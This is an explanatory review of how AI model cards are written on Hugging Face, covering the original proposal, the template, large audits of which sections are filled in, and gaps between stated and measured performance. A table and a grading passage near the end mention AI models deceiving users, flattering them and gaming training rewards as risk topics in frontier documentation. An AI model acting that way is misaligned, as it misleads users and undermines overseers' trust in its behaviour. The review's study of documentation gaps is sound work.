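# How AI model cards are written in practice: evidence on gaps and inconsistency

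## What a model card is and how the Hugging Face template works

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its purpose, training, evaluation and limitations. The model is a large file of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers what data it was trained on or which users it will work badly for. The card provides that information for engineers choosing between models, and for lawyers, policymakers and people affected by the model's output.

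Hugging Face runs the Hub, the largest public host of models, and most research on model cards concerns the cards there. Schölzel (2024), in *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, recounts that during the 2023 negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of general-purpose "foundation" models regulate themselves through model cards. Whether self-regulation would be enough, or whether the law should fix the format of model cards, depends a good deal on what developers write voluntarily.

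A model card covers one model and may be a page long, while a system card is a longer report, usually from a large developer, on a deployed AI system and its safety tests. People use the two terms loosely. For example, the *Appendix* to Hugging Face's model card guide includes OpenAI's system card for the image generator DALL-E 2 in a list of model cards and related documents.

### The 2019 proposal

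Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, introduced the idea. The nine researchers, eight of them at Google, posted the paper in October 2018 and published it at a conference in January 2019, hence the usual date of 2019. They wanted every released model to come with a record of one to two pages, under nine headings:

- **Model Details:** who built the model, when, which version and type it is, its licence, and where to send questions.
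- **Intended Use:** the uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope.
- **Factors:** the groups of people, recording equipment and surroundings across which performance may vary.
- **Metrics:** the performance measures, the decision thresholds, and how the developer estimated uncertainty.
- **Evaluation Data:** the test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and any preprocessing.
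- **Training Data:** the same for the training data where possible, and otherwise at least how the relevant groups are distributed in it.
- **Quantitative Analyses:** the results, for each factor separately and for factors in combination.
- **Ethical Considerations:** sensitive data, possible harms, and what the developer did about them.
- **Caveats and Recommendations:** anything left over, such as groups missing from the test data.

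The paper's argument depends on the Factors and Quantitative Analyses sections. A model can have a good average score and still fail badly for some groups of people, and at the time developers tended to learn of such failures only after release. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and later showed with collaborators that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues also point to car safety, where engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typically female proportions only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries. They ask for results on combinations of groups because looking at each characteristic separately can hide a problem. In a 1976 lawsuit, judges reasoned that General Motors could not have discriminated against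 Black women because it hired many women and many Black people, but the women it hired were white secretaries and the Black people were men who worked in its factories.

One of the paper's two example cards describes a model that labels photographs of faces as smiling or not smiling. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs labelled by gender and age, and calculated four kinds of error by gender, by age and by the two combined. All the error rates were between 4% and 14%, but the false discovery rate (the share of faces labelled "smiling" that are not smiling) was much higher for older men than for any other group. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning that the model missed more of their real smiles. A single accuracy figure would have shown neither problem. The researchers concluded from the breakdown that the model might suit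 an application that picks out "fun moments" from a photo collection, but might be a poor choice for a diverse audience.

The example also shows how hard it is to complete a model card. CelebA has no labels for race or skin type, so the card could not report the breakdown that Buolamwini's work had made famous. The card lists this gap under Caveats and Recommendations.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that standard reporting would let people compare models side by side, but they also allowed developers to tailor the sections, did not intend the list of sections to be exhaustive, and accepted that companies would keep some details private. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardize cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, deliberate or not. They considered a card as reliable as the person who writes it, and recommended outside audits and adversarial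 testing alongside it.

The nine-part outline is still a reference point. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) takes it as the standard template and uses a language model to rearrange existing Hugging Face cards to fit, which would hardly be necessary if the people who wrote those cards had followed the outline.

### From README to model page

Every model on the Hub has a repository, which is in effect a folder of files. If the folder contains a text file called README.md, the site displays it on the model's page as the model card. There is no separate form or submission, so even a two-line README is displayed as a model card.

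The file has two parts. At the top, between two lines of three hyphens, sits the metadata: machine-readable fields such as licence and language. Below it comes free text in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and tables. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the main documentation page, describes what the site does with the metadata:

| Field or tag | Effect on the site |
|---|---|
| `license` | Appears on the model's page; visitors can filter models by it |
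| `datasets` | Adds links to the training datasets; visitors can filter by dataset |
| `base_model` | Shows which earlier model this one derives from, and lets visitors find other derivatives |
| `pipeline_tag` | Gives the task, such as text generation, and determines which try-it-out widget appears |
| `new_version` | Adds a link to the model's successor |
| `model-index` | Displays evaluation results in a panel |
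| `not-for-all-audiences` | Puts a warning in front of the card, which visitors must click through |

Many software libraries automatically write metadata into the card when a developer uploads a model, and for models built with Hugging Face's own transformers library, the site infers the task from a configuration file. A completed metadata field is therefore weak evidence that anyone made an effort to document the model.

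Hugging Face does much less with the free text than with the metadata. It displays the text and turns any link to a research paper into a tag. Visitors can search for models with a given licence, but they can't filter for models whose authors explain the limitations. An author who wants an audience therefore has an immediate reason to fill in the metadata, but no such reason to write about bias.

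Hugging Face offers a template for the text of a model card, and its *Annotated Model Card Template* explains what belongs under each heading. The template starts with the model's name, a short summary and a table of contents, followed by fourteen main headings. Eight have no "optional" label: Model Details; Uses; Bias, Risks, and Limitations; Training Details; Evaluation; Environmental Impact; Model Card Contact; and How to Get Started with the Model. The other six are optional: Model Examination (for work on interpreting how the model functions), Technical Specifications, Citation, Glossary, More Information and Model Card Authors.

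The template defines some of the terms in its headings. A bias is a stereotype, or worse performance for some part of the population; a risk is a socially relevant problem that the model might cause; a limitation is a likely way for the model to fail. The Uses section separates direct use from use after further training or inside a larger product, and lists foreseeable misuse. The Environmental Impact section covers the hardware, the hours of computing, the cloud provider and region, and the carbon emitted.

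The template adds an environmental section and starter code to the 2019 outline, and Factors and Metrics are now only subheadings under Evaluation. Hugging Face still tells authors that evaluation should ideally be broken down by task, domain and population subgroup, which is the practice Mitchell and colleagues designed the card for. But it acknowledges that authors most commonly use the section for aggregate benchmark scores.

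An author can load the template with a button. According to Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*, this fills the README with placeholders for the author to replace. The company had already used placeholders in dataset cards, the equivalent documents for datasets. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) explains that the sections of those cards contain the words "More Information Needed" to encourage authors and others to complete them later. A README can therefore have a full set of headings but no information, so counting headings can overstate how complete it is.

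### Required, recommended and checked

Hugging Face does not require developers to write a model card. *Building a model card*, a chapter of its online course, states that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models" and that developers need not include every section, though it recommends filling in as many as possible. The wording is a little less clear in Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (2022), where staff wrote that the company had introduced "documentation requirements" as the site grew. The course is more specific, and the main documentation page also describes only what a card "should" include.

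Hugging Face's recommendations vary from page to page. The main documentation page lists five things to describe, the release checklist lists six, the course lists seven, and the template has fourteen headings. The course chapter's opening list includes "Limitations and bias", but the explanations that follow skip that section and cover "Variable and metrics" instead. An author could follow any one of these pages and produce a card that looks incomplete by the standard of another.

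Hugging Face's documented checks cover a card's metadata. *Repository Cards* describes a function in the Hugging Face Python library that runs a card through the site's validation before uploading it and raises an error if the card fails. In the forum thread *Llama 3.1 licence not allowed in hub upload?*, a developer had entered `llama3.1` as the licence and got an error listing the permitted values. Another, in *botocore.exceptions.ClientError*, posted a message showing that the site had rejected an upload during "YAML metadata verification" (YAML is the notation used for the metadata block). Checking the licence against a list catches a misspelling, but not a permitted value that is wrong for the model. The main documentation page mentions no check on the text below the metadata block.

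### The Model Card Guidebook

The current template comes from Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*, by Ezi Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell was also first author of the original model card proposal. They released the guidebook in December 2022, most probably on the 20th. Schölzel gives both that date and 12 December, but the 12th looks like a slip, since he gives the same day a year earlier for an unrelated change to the site. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), the largest study of model cards, uses a snapshot from 1 October 2022, more than two months before either date, so its cards cannot show what effect the guidebook had.

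The guidebook brought together an updated template, an annotated version, a writing tool, a user study and a survey of other documentation methods. It aimed for one document that would serve developers, students, policymakers and people affected by a model, and acknowledged that this is difficult.

The Hugging Face template divides the work of writing a model card among three roles. The developer, who writes the code and runs the training, supplies the training procedure, technical specifications and evaluation results. The "sociotechnic", who is skilled at analysing how technology and society interact over time, is needed for the parts on bias and risk. This could be a lawyer, an ethicist or a sociologist. The project organizer fills in the model details and uses, and acts as the contact for updates. One person may hold several roles, and a hobbyist adapting an existing model presumably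 holds all three, including that of the sociotechnic.

The writing tool is a web form that needs no programming, lets a team divide up the sections, and supplies suggested text. To create that text, the guidebook team collected the passages on limitations and bias from cards across the Hub, noting that subsections on risk were largely absent. They then used the recurring wording from widely downloaded models to build suggested text for each type of model, with a default for authors who do not specify a type. Hugging Face's *User Studies* describes the aim as helping newcomers produce a card easily and prompting experienced authors to add more. The tool may well do both, but an author can also accept a stock paragraph about a class of models under Bias, Risks, and Limitations without testing anything.

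Hugging Face has also written cards for other people's models. The guidebook team used its templates to generate cards for the 200 most downloaded models on the site, and Hugging Face has committed to documenting its most popular models. A thorough card for a popular model may therefore be weak evidence of how well the model's developer documents its work.

For the user study, the team listed the sections that recurred in the cards of roughly the 100 most downloaded models that had one. They combined these with the structure of the card for BLOOM, a large open language model, to draft a layout. Eight people then answered a survey: two machine learning engineers, a regulatory lawyer, a developer advocate, an executive assistant, a monetization lead, a policy manager who also did AI research, and a research intern. They commented on three card designs, one plain and two interactive, and ranked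 the sections by which they would read first and which would be easiest to write.

Respondents found the sections on uses and on limitations and risks the hardest to write. In its summary, the team calls Bias, Risks, and Limitations the most challenging and time-consuming section, although it ranked second in both the order in which people wrote sections and the order in which they read them. The survey had only eight respondents, and it is unclear how many of them had ever written a card. The reading and writing orders may also be unreliable, because respondents largely reproduced the order in which the survey listed the sections. The finding on difficulty is less affected by that problem, and it is plausible because a developer can copy the training settings from a file but has to investigate which people the model works poorly for.

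In the free-text answers, one respondent disliked "empty model cards" and cards that lack the licence information customers need. Another complained that cards often follow completely different layouts, so readers have to work out each one. In a note on that answer, the guidebook team took it as support for a standardized format and for tools that make cards easier to write.

### Changes since 2022

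The annotated template still carries its 2022 citation, and it is uncertain how far its headings have changed since then. The clearest addition is the release checklist, which the template now links to at the top and which was not among the guidebook's resources. The checklist is shorter and more practical. It covers metadata, a description of the model, code examples, technical specifications, performance, and limitations and biases, and much of the rest is about helping a model get noticed. It has no counterpart to the three roles. Hugging Face instead offers developers an add-on that lets a coding agent handle the upload, the metadata and the card.

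Evaluation results are also moving out of the card. Under the older arrangement, authors put scores in the README's metadata block. Under the checklist, which includes a sample entry dated March 2026, they create separate files in a folder named `.eval_results`, each tied to a benchmark dataset on the Hub. Anyone can propose a score for someone else's model, and the site marks such scores with a "community" badge. A researcher who reads only the README may miss results shown on the model's page.

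## Which sections are filled in: the study of 32,111 model cards

Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined which topics developers cover in their model cards and which they leave out in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2024. The preprint, *What's documented in AI?*, describes the method and results in detail. Six of the eight researchers were at Stanford or Cornell. The other two, Nazneen Rajani and Ezi Ozoani, worked at Hugging Face, and Ozoani also co-wrote the Model Card Guidebook.

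The data come from a snapshot of the Hub taken on 1 October 2022. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks at the time, and by 4 March 2023 it had reached 145,306, almost twice the number in the snapshot. The results describe practice in late 2022, before most of today's models existed.

### Models with and without a card

The snapshot contained 74,970 model repositories from 20,455 accounts. Of these, 32,111 repositories (42.8%), from 6,392 accounts, had a card. The preprint gives this share correctly in a figure caption but as 44.2% in the text. The share has since risen to 67.04%, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

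The models with cards drew 90.5% of all downloads, about 13 times as many per model as those without. So few people used most of the undocumented models. The researchers take the figure as a sign that cards help models get adopted, but it could easily have other causes. A well-staffed team is more likely both to make a good model and to write a card for it, and developers have a reason to document a model once it becomes popular.

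Downloads are also only a rough measure of use. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for a particular file, by default config.json. A program that requests this file each time it starts can add a download each time, without anyone looking at the card.

### Sorting the text by keyword

Model card writers use different headings for the same subject. One may describe training under "Training Procedure" and another under "Training Results", so a count of exact headings would miss many relevant sections. The researchers first removed the tables, code, links and images from each README. They then searched both the headings and the text beneath them for keywords, and used these to sort the sections into seven categories based on Hugging Face's template: Training, Evaluation, Uses, Limitations, Environmental Impact, Citation and How to Start. For example,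 they put a section that mentioned CO2 under Environmental Impact even if its heading was "Model Trained Using AutoTrain".

The keyword method assigned a category to 89.51% of sections, and the researchers cite this as validation, but that figure doesn't show whether the categories were correct. Testing that would require people to label a sample by hand, and the preprint reports no such test.

These are the fill rates that the researchers give for all cards and for the 100 most downloaded:

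| Section | All 32,111 cards | Top 100 by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental Impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Uses and How to Start are filled in at rates between those of Limitations and Training. The abstract lists environmental impact, limitations and evaluation as the sections filled in least, although Citation has a lower rate than limitations or evaluation. The 2019 outline by Mitchell and colleagues had no Environmental Impact heading, which makes that section's very low rate less surprising.

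The most popular models have clearly better cards, but the advantage shrinks quickly further down the ranking. Among the 1,000 most downloaded models, 22.1% of cards have a Limitations section. For the 900 models below the top 100, the rate is about 20%, barely above the average for all cards. The top 1,000 are slightly less likely than cards in general to have a Training section (71.0%). Hugging Face staff may also have generated some of the top 100's cards, since they did this for the 200 most downloaded models, but it is unclear whether they had started by October 2022.

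Length also explains part of the gap. The average card has 191 words, compared with 384 in the top 1,000 and 521 in the top 100. Because the researchers searched the body of each section for keywords, a longer card has more chances to be counted in a category, even if its author didn't intend to cover that subject.

Removing the tables probably affected Evaluation most, because authors often present benchmark scores in a table. A section with only a table under its "Evaluation" heading may still have counted as filled in, but its scores would have been missing from the text the researchers analysed. The count probably also missed scores in the metadata block. The 15.4% is best read as the share of cards that discuss evaluation in prose, and the share that report some result is likely to be higher.

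### Sections that software writes

The researchers found Environmental Impact sections in 639 of the 32,111 cards. In 542 of them (84.8%), the text matched the stock wording of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two Hugging Face tools that train a model for the user and write part of the card. A person may have written the section in the other 97 cards, which are 0.3% of all the cards studied.

*Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023) found reported carbon emissions for 1,417 of 170,464 models, or 0.83%, in March 2023. This is close to the 0.85% (639 of 74,970 repositories) found by a different method in the October snapshot. About 1,293 of the 1,417 models came from AutoTrain. Castaño and colleagues suspected that many of these were of low quality, because their only documentation was the emissions figure.

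The larger study supports the tools, saying they make developers more aware of emissions. They may, but an automatically generated figure, like automatic metadata, doesn't show that the developer thought about emissions. The tools show that a section can become common without any effort from authors if a computer can measure its contents, which isn't possible for a model's intended uses.

Software probably fills in many of the training sections too, although the study does not count these separately. Hugging Face's transformers library includes a tool called the Trainer, which writes a card at the end of a training run. It fills in the training settings, the results and the software versions. It also creates the headings "Model description", "Intended uses & limitations" and "Training and evaluation data", and puts "More information needed" under each.

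A card on the Hub called *test_trainer*, from a later version of the library, shows the result when an author adds nothing further. It gives the learning rate, the batch sizes and the loss after each of three passes through the data. It describes the model as a fine-tuned version of an unnamed model "on the None dataset", and all three placeholders are still there. A hidden comment at the top says the author "should probably proofread and complete it". A keyword search would presumably find the card's Training section, but a reader would not learn what the model does.

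The study does not report how many of its cards came from the Trainer. Many probably did, because two sentences that the researchers print as typical of their sample, "The following hyperparameters were used during training" and "It achieves the following results on the evaluation set", match stock lines in the library's code. The preprint also does not explain how the keyword search treated placeholders, or a heading that covers both uses and limitations. Empty sections may have inflated the 17.4% if the search put "Intended uses & limitations" under Limitations, but if it put the heading only under Uses, the count missed real limitations written there.

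### Trends over time

The researchers also estimated how fill rates changed over time, using a regression that adjusts for model type (audio, vision, text and so on). The rate for Training rose by 0.23 percentage points a week, equivalent to about 12 points a year, and the rate for Limitations fell by 0.28 points a week, equivalent to about 15 a year. The rates for How to Start, Citation, Evaluation and Uses also fell, while the rate for Environmental Impact rose by only 0.02 points a week.

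The preprint does not define "Time (week)", a variable in its regression table. It is most likely the week in which each model was created, since the data come from a single snapshot. If so, the study compared older cards with newer ones rather than tracking how each card was revised, and the older cards had had more time to gain extra sections.

In their discussion, the researchers interpret the trend as "an increasing reluctance to address the limitations of models". But a change in who was uploading models, and with what tools, would produce the same numbers. If a growing share of cards came straight from the Trainer, the Training section would be filled in more often and most other sections less often, even if no developer had become more reluctant. The regression does not adjust for the tool, the author or the popularity of the model.

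The p-values probably overstate the certainty of the results, though they are extremely small (the one for Training has 243 zeros after the decimal point). The average account had five cards, and someone who uploads five models may well paste the same text into each card. If the regression treated those cards as five independent observations, it had less information than the sample size suggests.

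### What the sections discuss

To find out what authors wrote under four of the headings, the researchers grouped sentences by theme with a software package called BERTopic. They split each section into sentences, and a small language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar numbers. The software then compressed these lists, grouped the sentences that lay close together, and set aside those that fitted no group. To show what each group was about, it scored the words in it:

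score of a word in a group = (frequency in the group) × log(1 + A ÷ frequency across all groups)

Here A is the average number of words per group. A word scores highly if it is common in one group and rare in the others. The researchers read the top words and sample sentences, merged groups that seemed to belong together, and named the resulting themes. For example, they merged a group about Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, with one about BookCorpus, a collection of books, because both concerned training data. A section counted towards a theme if it contained at least one sentence from that theme.

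The percentages below are shares of the cards that have the section in question:

| Section | Theme | All cards | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Data limitations | 30.1% | 51.4% |
| Limitations | Model limitations | 27.2% | 54.0% |
| Limitations | Disclaimers | 11.6% | 89.2% |
| Uses | What the model is for | 58.2% | 82.1% |
| Uses | How to operate it | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| Uses | Misuse and unsuitable uses | 8.1% | 44.6% |
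| Evaluation | Test data | 37.8% | 51.9% |
| Evaluation | Results | 26.9% | 88.8% |
| Training | Training settings | 39.5% | 72.2% |
| Training | Training data | 32.7% | 87.3% |
| Training | Training procedure | 25.1% | 51.9% |

About 5,590 of the 32,111 cards (17.4%) have a Limitations section. Of those, 27.2%, or about 1,520 cards, discuss limitations of the model itself. That is 4.7% of all cards and 2% of all repositories on the Hub at the time. Even in the top 100, only about a fifth of cards have a Limitations section that discusses the model's own limitations.

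The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because some authors will have mentioned a weakness elsewhere in the card and the software discarded sentences that fitted no group. The shares for the three Limitations themes add up to 69%, so at least 31% of the sections contain none of them. Those sections might be placeholders, or they might describe problems too unusual to form a group. This method is bad at finding limitations peculiar to one model, which are often the most useful kind to report.

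Popular and ordinary cards differ most in their use of disclaimers, which appear in 89.2% of the top 100's Limitations sections. One typical disclaimer says that third parties are responsible for mitigating any risks from their use of the model. Such a sentence gives no information about when the model fails, though it may protect the developer and deter careless users.

The model limitations theme mixes useful statements with vague ones. In one sample sentence, an author gives users a warning they can act on: a summarizing model may ignore anything beyond the first 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). In another, an author says that the model builds on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and "may have the same biases", which anyone could write about any BERT-based model without testing it. The study counts both sentences equally because its method records whether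 a statement about limitations is present, not how informative it is. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review that graded 100 Hugging Face cards for depth, found that cards often mention limitations and bias but rarely in any detail.

The researchers also observe that Evaluation sections tend to give one score for a whole test set, rather than the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues wanted. The preprint gives no count of cards with such a breakdown.

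### The download experiment

The researchers also tested whether a better card brings a model more downloads. They chose 42 models that ranked in the top 5,000 by downloads, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One researcher, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model, taking 40 minutes per card on average. The new cards averaged 597 words, longer than those of the top 100 models. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, they randomly picked 92 models that met the same conditions and left them unchanged.

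They compared the three weeks before the upload with the three weeks after, using a method called difference-in-differences:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × Treated + β₂ × After + β₃ × Treated × After

Y is a model's downloads in a given week divided by that model's own average before the upload, so that very popular models do not dominate the results. "Treated" is 1 for models that got a new card and 0 for the others, and "After" is 1 for the weeks after the upload. β₀ is the comparison group's level before the upload, and β₁ is the difference between the two groups in that period. Because of the division, β₀ should be about 1 and β₁ about 0. β₂ is the change in the comparison group, which captures anything that affected all models, such as a holiday. β₃ is the extra change in the models with new cards, which is the estimated effect of the card.

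In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%). The comparison group showed no significant change, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.01). The 29.0% is the total rise for the models with new cards (β₂ + β₃), not the effect of the cards alone. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison group, so the cards made no visible difference.

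The researchers suggest two explanations, neither of them convincing: Thanksgiving may have hidden the effect in the first batch, and the samples were small. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within the three weeks after both uploads, and a holiday that affects all models should show up in β₂ anyway. As for sample size, the first batch was larger and gave the more precise result. Its interval for the treated models runs from −1.5% to 5.9%, entirely below the second batch's. A few unusual models in the second batch could account for the difference. In a group of 16, one model whose downloads quintupled would raise the average by 25 percentage points.

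The preprint's abstract describes the experiment's result as a moderate correlation between adding cards and weekly downloads. Liang and colleagues left the experiment out of the journal version's abstract. Hugging Face would benefit from a finding that cards attract users, and a member of its staff wrote the cards, so it would be valuable for outsiders to repeat the experiment. The affiliation matters less for the fill rates, which do not make the company look good, and the team has published its analysis code.

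Even a clear positive result would be weak evidence of an incentive to write the sections that are usually missing. The experiment compared a full card with almost nothing, so any gain could have come from the description of the model or the instructions for running it. To learn whether disclosing limitations attracts users or drives them away, researchers would have to add only a Limitations section to some cards and leave it out of others. Developers currently have no evidence that writing one would increase downloads.

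## How other studies measured model cards, and where they disagree

Estimates of the share of model cards that cover risks or limitations range from 4% to 75%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between cards, because researchers sampled different models in different years, but much of it comes from how they measured coverage. Liang and colleagues' figure of 17.4% for limitations comes from a keyword count, so it measures only whether a card mentions them. Judging whether the text is specific enough to use takes closer reading.

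### Presence and substance

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read 132 documents by hand: 50 model cards from Hugging Face, 24 from GitHub, 28 from companies and, for comparison, 30 GitHub READMEs that didn't mention model cards. The team first tried to grade how well each document covered a topic, but the graders disagreed too often, so it switched to 22 yes/no questions about whether the information was there.

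On 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents got a yes. About 32% covered uses to avoid, 35% discussed bias or ethics at all, and under 10% supported such a discussion with measurements. The company cards did best. The Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as the READMEs whose authors had never mentioned model cards, and only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias.

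On a yes/no question about the intended input, a card with little detail can score the same as a thorough one. One Hugging Face card describes its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model". Users can tell from this that the input should be Dutch, but not whether the model suits news, reviews or transcribed speech. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces, gives the exact image size and the conditions in which the model may fail: objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and dim light.

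The audit's scores also understate what readers could learn from a card's links, because the raters generally did not open linked papers. Of the Hugging Face cards, 44% simply presented the model as an implementation of such a paper.

Many cards had headings with no text under them. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) examined a random sample of 378 non-empty cards from the Hub as it stood on 4 July 2022. It found a heading for intended use in 52.4% of the cards, but about six in ten of those headings (31% of all cards) were empty. Only about a fifth of the cards had any text there. For training data, 57.7% of the cards had a heading, and 30.2% of all cards had an empty one. If the researchers treated placeholders as empty, the Trainer's ready-made headings are a likely source of these empty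 sections.

By 2024, most risk sections on the Hub were untouched template text. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, searched 461,181 cards from July 2024 for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics. They found one in 64,116 cards, or 14%. About 85% of these sections had no real content, nearly always because the author had left the default template unchanged. Only 9,668 cards, or 2.1% of the total, named any risk in their risk section. The team also found that 96% of the sections were exact duplicates, and ended up with 2,672 distinct ones. The 2.1% figure excludes risks mentioned elsewhere in a card, but it is the best available estimate of how many cards across the whole Hub say something substantive about risk. It is a generous estimate, because a copied sentence about possible bias is enough for a card to count.

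Rao and colleagues also ran their search on the October 2022 snapshot that Liang and colleagues had used, and found risk sections in 17.3% of cards. By 2024 that share had fallen by about three percentage points, a rare comparison over time using the same search method. The number of distinct risk sections grew about eightfold between the two dates, while the number of cards grew fourteenfold. *RiskRAG* (2025), a related paper that uses the same 2024 counts, offers a possible reason. Developers in its design study reported that they usually concentrate on the technical parts of a card and often overlook risks.

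The 4% estimate comes from *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), which examined the 500 most downloaded sentiment classifiers as of August 2024. These models sort text into positive, negative and neutral. Four annotators checked each card for 39 elements of Hugging Face's template and marked each element as fully, partly or not covered. They found nothing on bias, risks and limitations in 96% of cards, nothing on out-of-scope uses in 99%, and nothing on training data in 68%. For 23% of the models, they could not tell which output label meant "positive", because the model returned unexplained names such as "Label0".

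The 75% estimate covers only the most popular models and depends on a very loose list of keywords. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026. All but two had a card (99.6%), and 376 (75.2%) had what they call "safety-specific fields". They identified these fields by searching for words linked to the risk categories of NIST, the US standards agency. The list includes "availability" and any word that begins with "capabilit" or "environment", so text about a model's coding capabilities or how to set up a Python environment counts as a match.

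Chae and colleagues found 256 models with keywords for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but only 183 with keywords for harmful bias. This is odd, because few developers of ordinary models write about nuclear weapons. It probably happened because the keyword list for the weapons category includes "capabilit", which also matches text unrelated to weapons. The 75.2% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of cards that discuss safety than to an estimate. The researchers also observe that safety sections often consist of broad disclaimers, such as a statement that the model "may generate harmful content", without saying what was tested or when the safeguards fail. They do not count how often this happens.

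### Section names

Model card authors rarely use the same name for the same topic. *AI Transparency Atlas*, published in December 2025, collected the headings from 100 Hugging Face cards and from the documentation of five frontier models (the most capable models of the time), and found 947 different section names. Information about usage appeared under 97 labels, evaluation under 52, training under 38, and the licence under 8.

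The 947 headings average nine new ones per document across 105 documents. That is less alarming than the total, since a long system card can have dozens of headings that make sense only for that model. The counts for single topics are better evidence, but they are rough because the researchers used fuzzy matching to group names with similar wording, and "usage" may well combine what a model is for with how to run it. People can cope with most of this variety, but a program that looks for one heading would miss sections with other names, so Liang and colleagues searched for keywords.

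The five frontier developers differ in what they cover as well as in what they call it:

| Model | What the documentation emphasizes |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Training data, architecture, sustainability, safety evaluations |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Refusals, resistance to adversarial prompts, abilities that could also serve harmful ends, data and training |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Environmental footprint, compressed versions of the model, safeguards, critical risks, fine-tuning |
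| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Attack tests by several outside organizations, biological and cyber risks, deception, flattery of users |
| Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) | Risks when the model acts on its own, alignment, interpretability, gaming of training rewards, the model's own welfare |

Part of the difference is in the type of document, since OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards and the other three published model cards. The table also lists only what each document emphasizes, so a topic missing from one row may still appear in that developer's document. But anyone comparing the five on energy use or deception, for example, would have to search each document and might find no matching test.

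The researchers also recorded whether each of the 100 Hugging Face cards covered eleven topics. They write that several important categories fell below 50%, but the only such figure in their text is for interpretability, at about 20%. Out-of-scope uses and bias each appear in roughly 60% of cards, and safety evaluation in about 65%. The low figure for interpretability is weak evidence of neglect, because Hugging Face's template marks that section as optional. The 60% for bias is far above the 4% that Kadasi and colleagues found, most likely because the samples differ. The 100 cards cover a range of model types and sizes and do not appear to have been chosen at random, while many of the 500 sentiment classifiers are models that hardly anyone uses.

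In a separate test, the team had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 models, using anything a web search could find. Deception was the weakest topic, where the 50 models lost 148 of 200 possible points (four per model). These scores measure public information as a whole rather than model cards, and they depend on the team's decision to weight safety topics heavily.

### Machine-readable fields

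In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AI bills of materials for the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, data, licences and documentation. The researchers used a generator from OWASP, a software security organization. The generator reads a model's repository and fills in a fixed list of fields.

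It filled in a licence for 73.14% of the models, datasets for 39.35%, technical limitations for 16.74%, a safety risk assessment for 9.76% and intended use for none.

That zero can't reflect what the cards contain. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found text under intended-use headings in about a fifth of the cards they read, and among almost 98,000 fairly popular models, some developers must have stated an intended use. Six other fields in the inventory's model-card category were also exactly zero, including evaluation metrics and information about training, two of the topics developers write about most. The obvious explanation is that the generator never fills these fields in, or looks for them where nobody puts them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction logic may affect which fields appear, but they still present the zeros as gaps in documentation.

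Nearly every inventory had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that was more than a placeholder. It is unlikely that so few of these developers described their models, so the tool is probably at fault here too.

The 16.74% for limitations is probably close to Liang and colleagues' 17.4% only by coincidence. Liang and colleagues counted cards at every level of popularity, while Erfan and colleagues left out the least used models. Erfan and colleagues' mix of tasks is also unusual, since about 84% of their models generate text. Most importantly, a tool that misses every statement of intended use may also miss many statements of limitations, and nobody has measured how many. The figure for datasets is also hard to compare, because it counts only named datasets, whereas the 74.3% of cards with a Training section in 2022 includes cards with any text about training, even a list of settings.

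Some of the 2026 figures also suggest mass-produced cards. The generator found limitations for 84% of the models that had a dataset and a paper but no licence, against 37% of those that had all three. Careful authors usually include a licence, but a large batch of near-identical cards would produce this pattern, and Rao and colleagues showed that copying is common.

### Stated and measured performance

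A complete card can still be wrong. Kadasi and colleagues tried to check the scores in their 500 cards by running the models on three public datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two measures: the share of the model's assigned labels that are correct and the share of true cases it finds.

About 60% of the cards had no score to check. About 88% of the models the researchers could compare scored lower on the public datasets than their cards reported. The paper's abstract concludes that about 88% of authors "overstate their models' performance".

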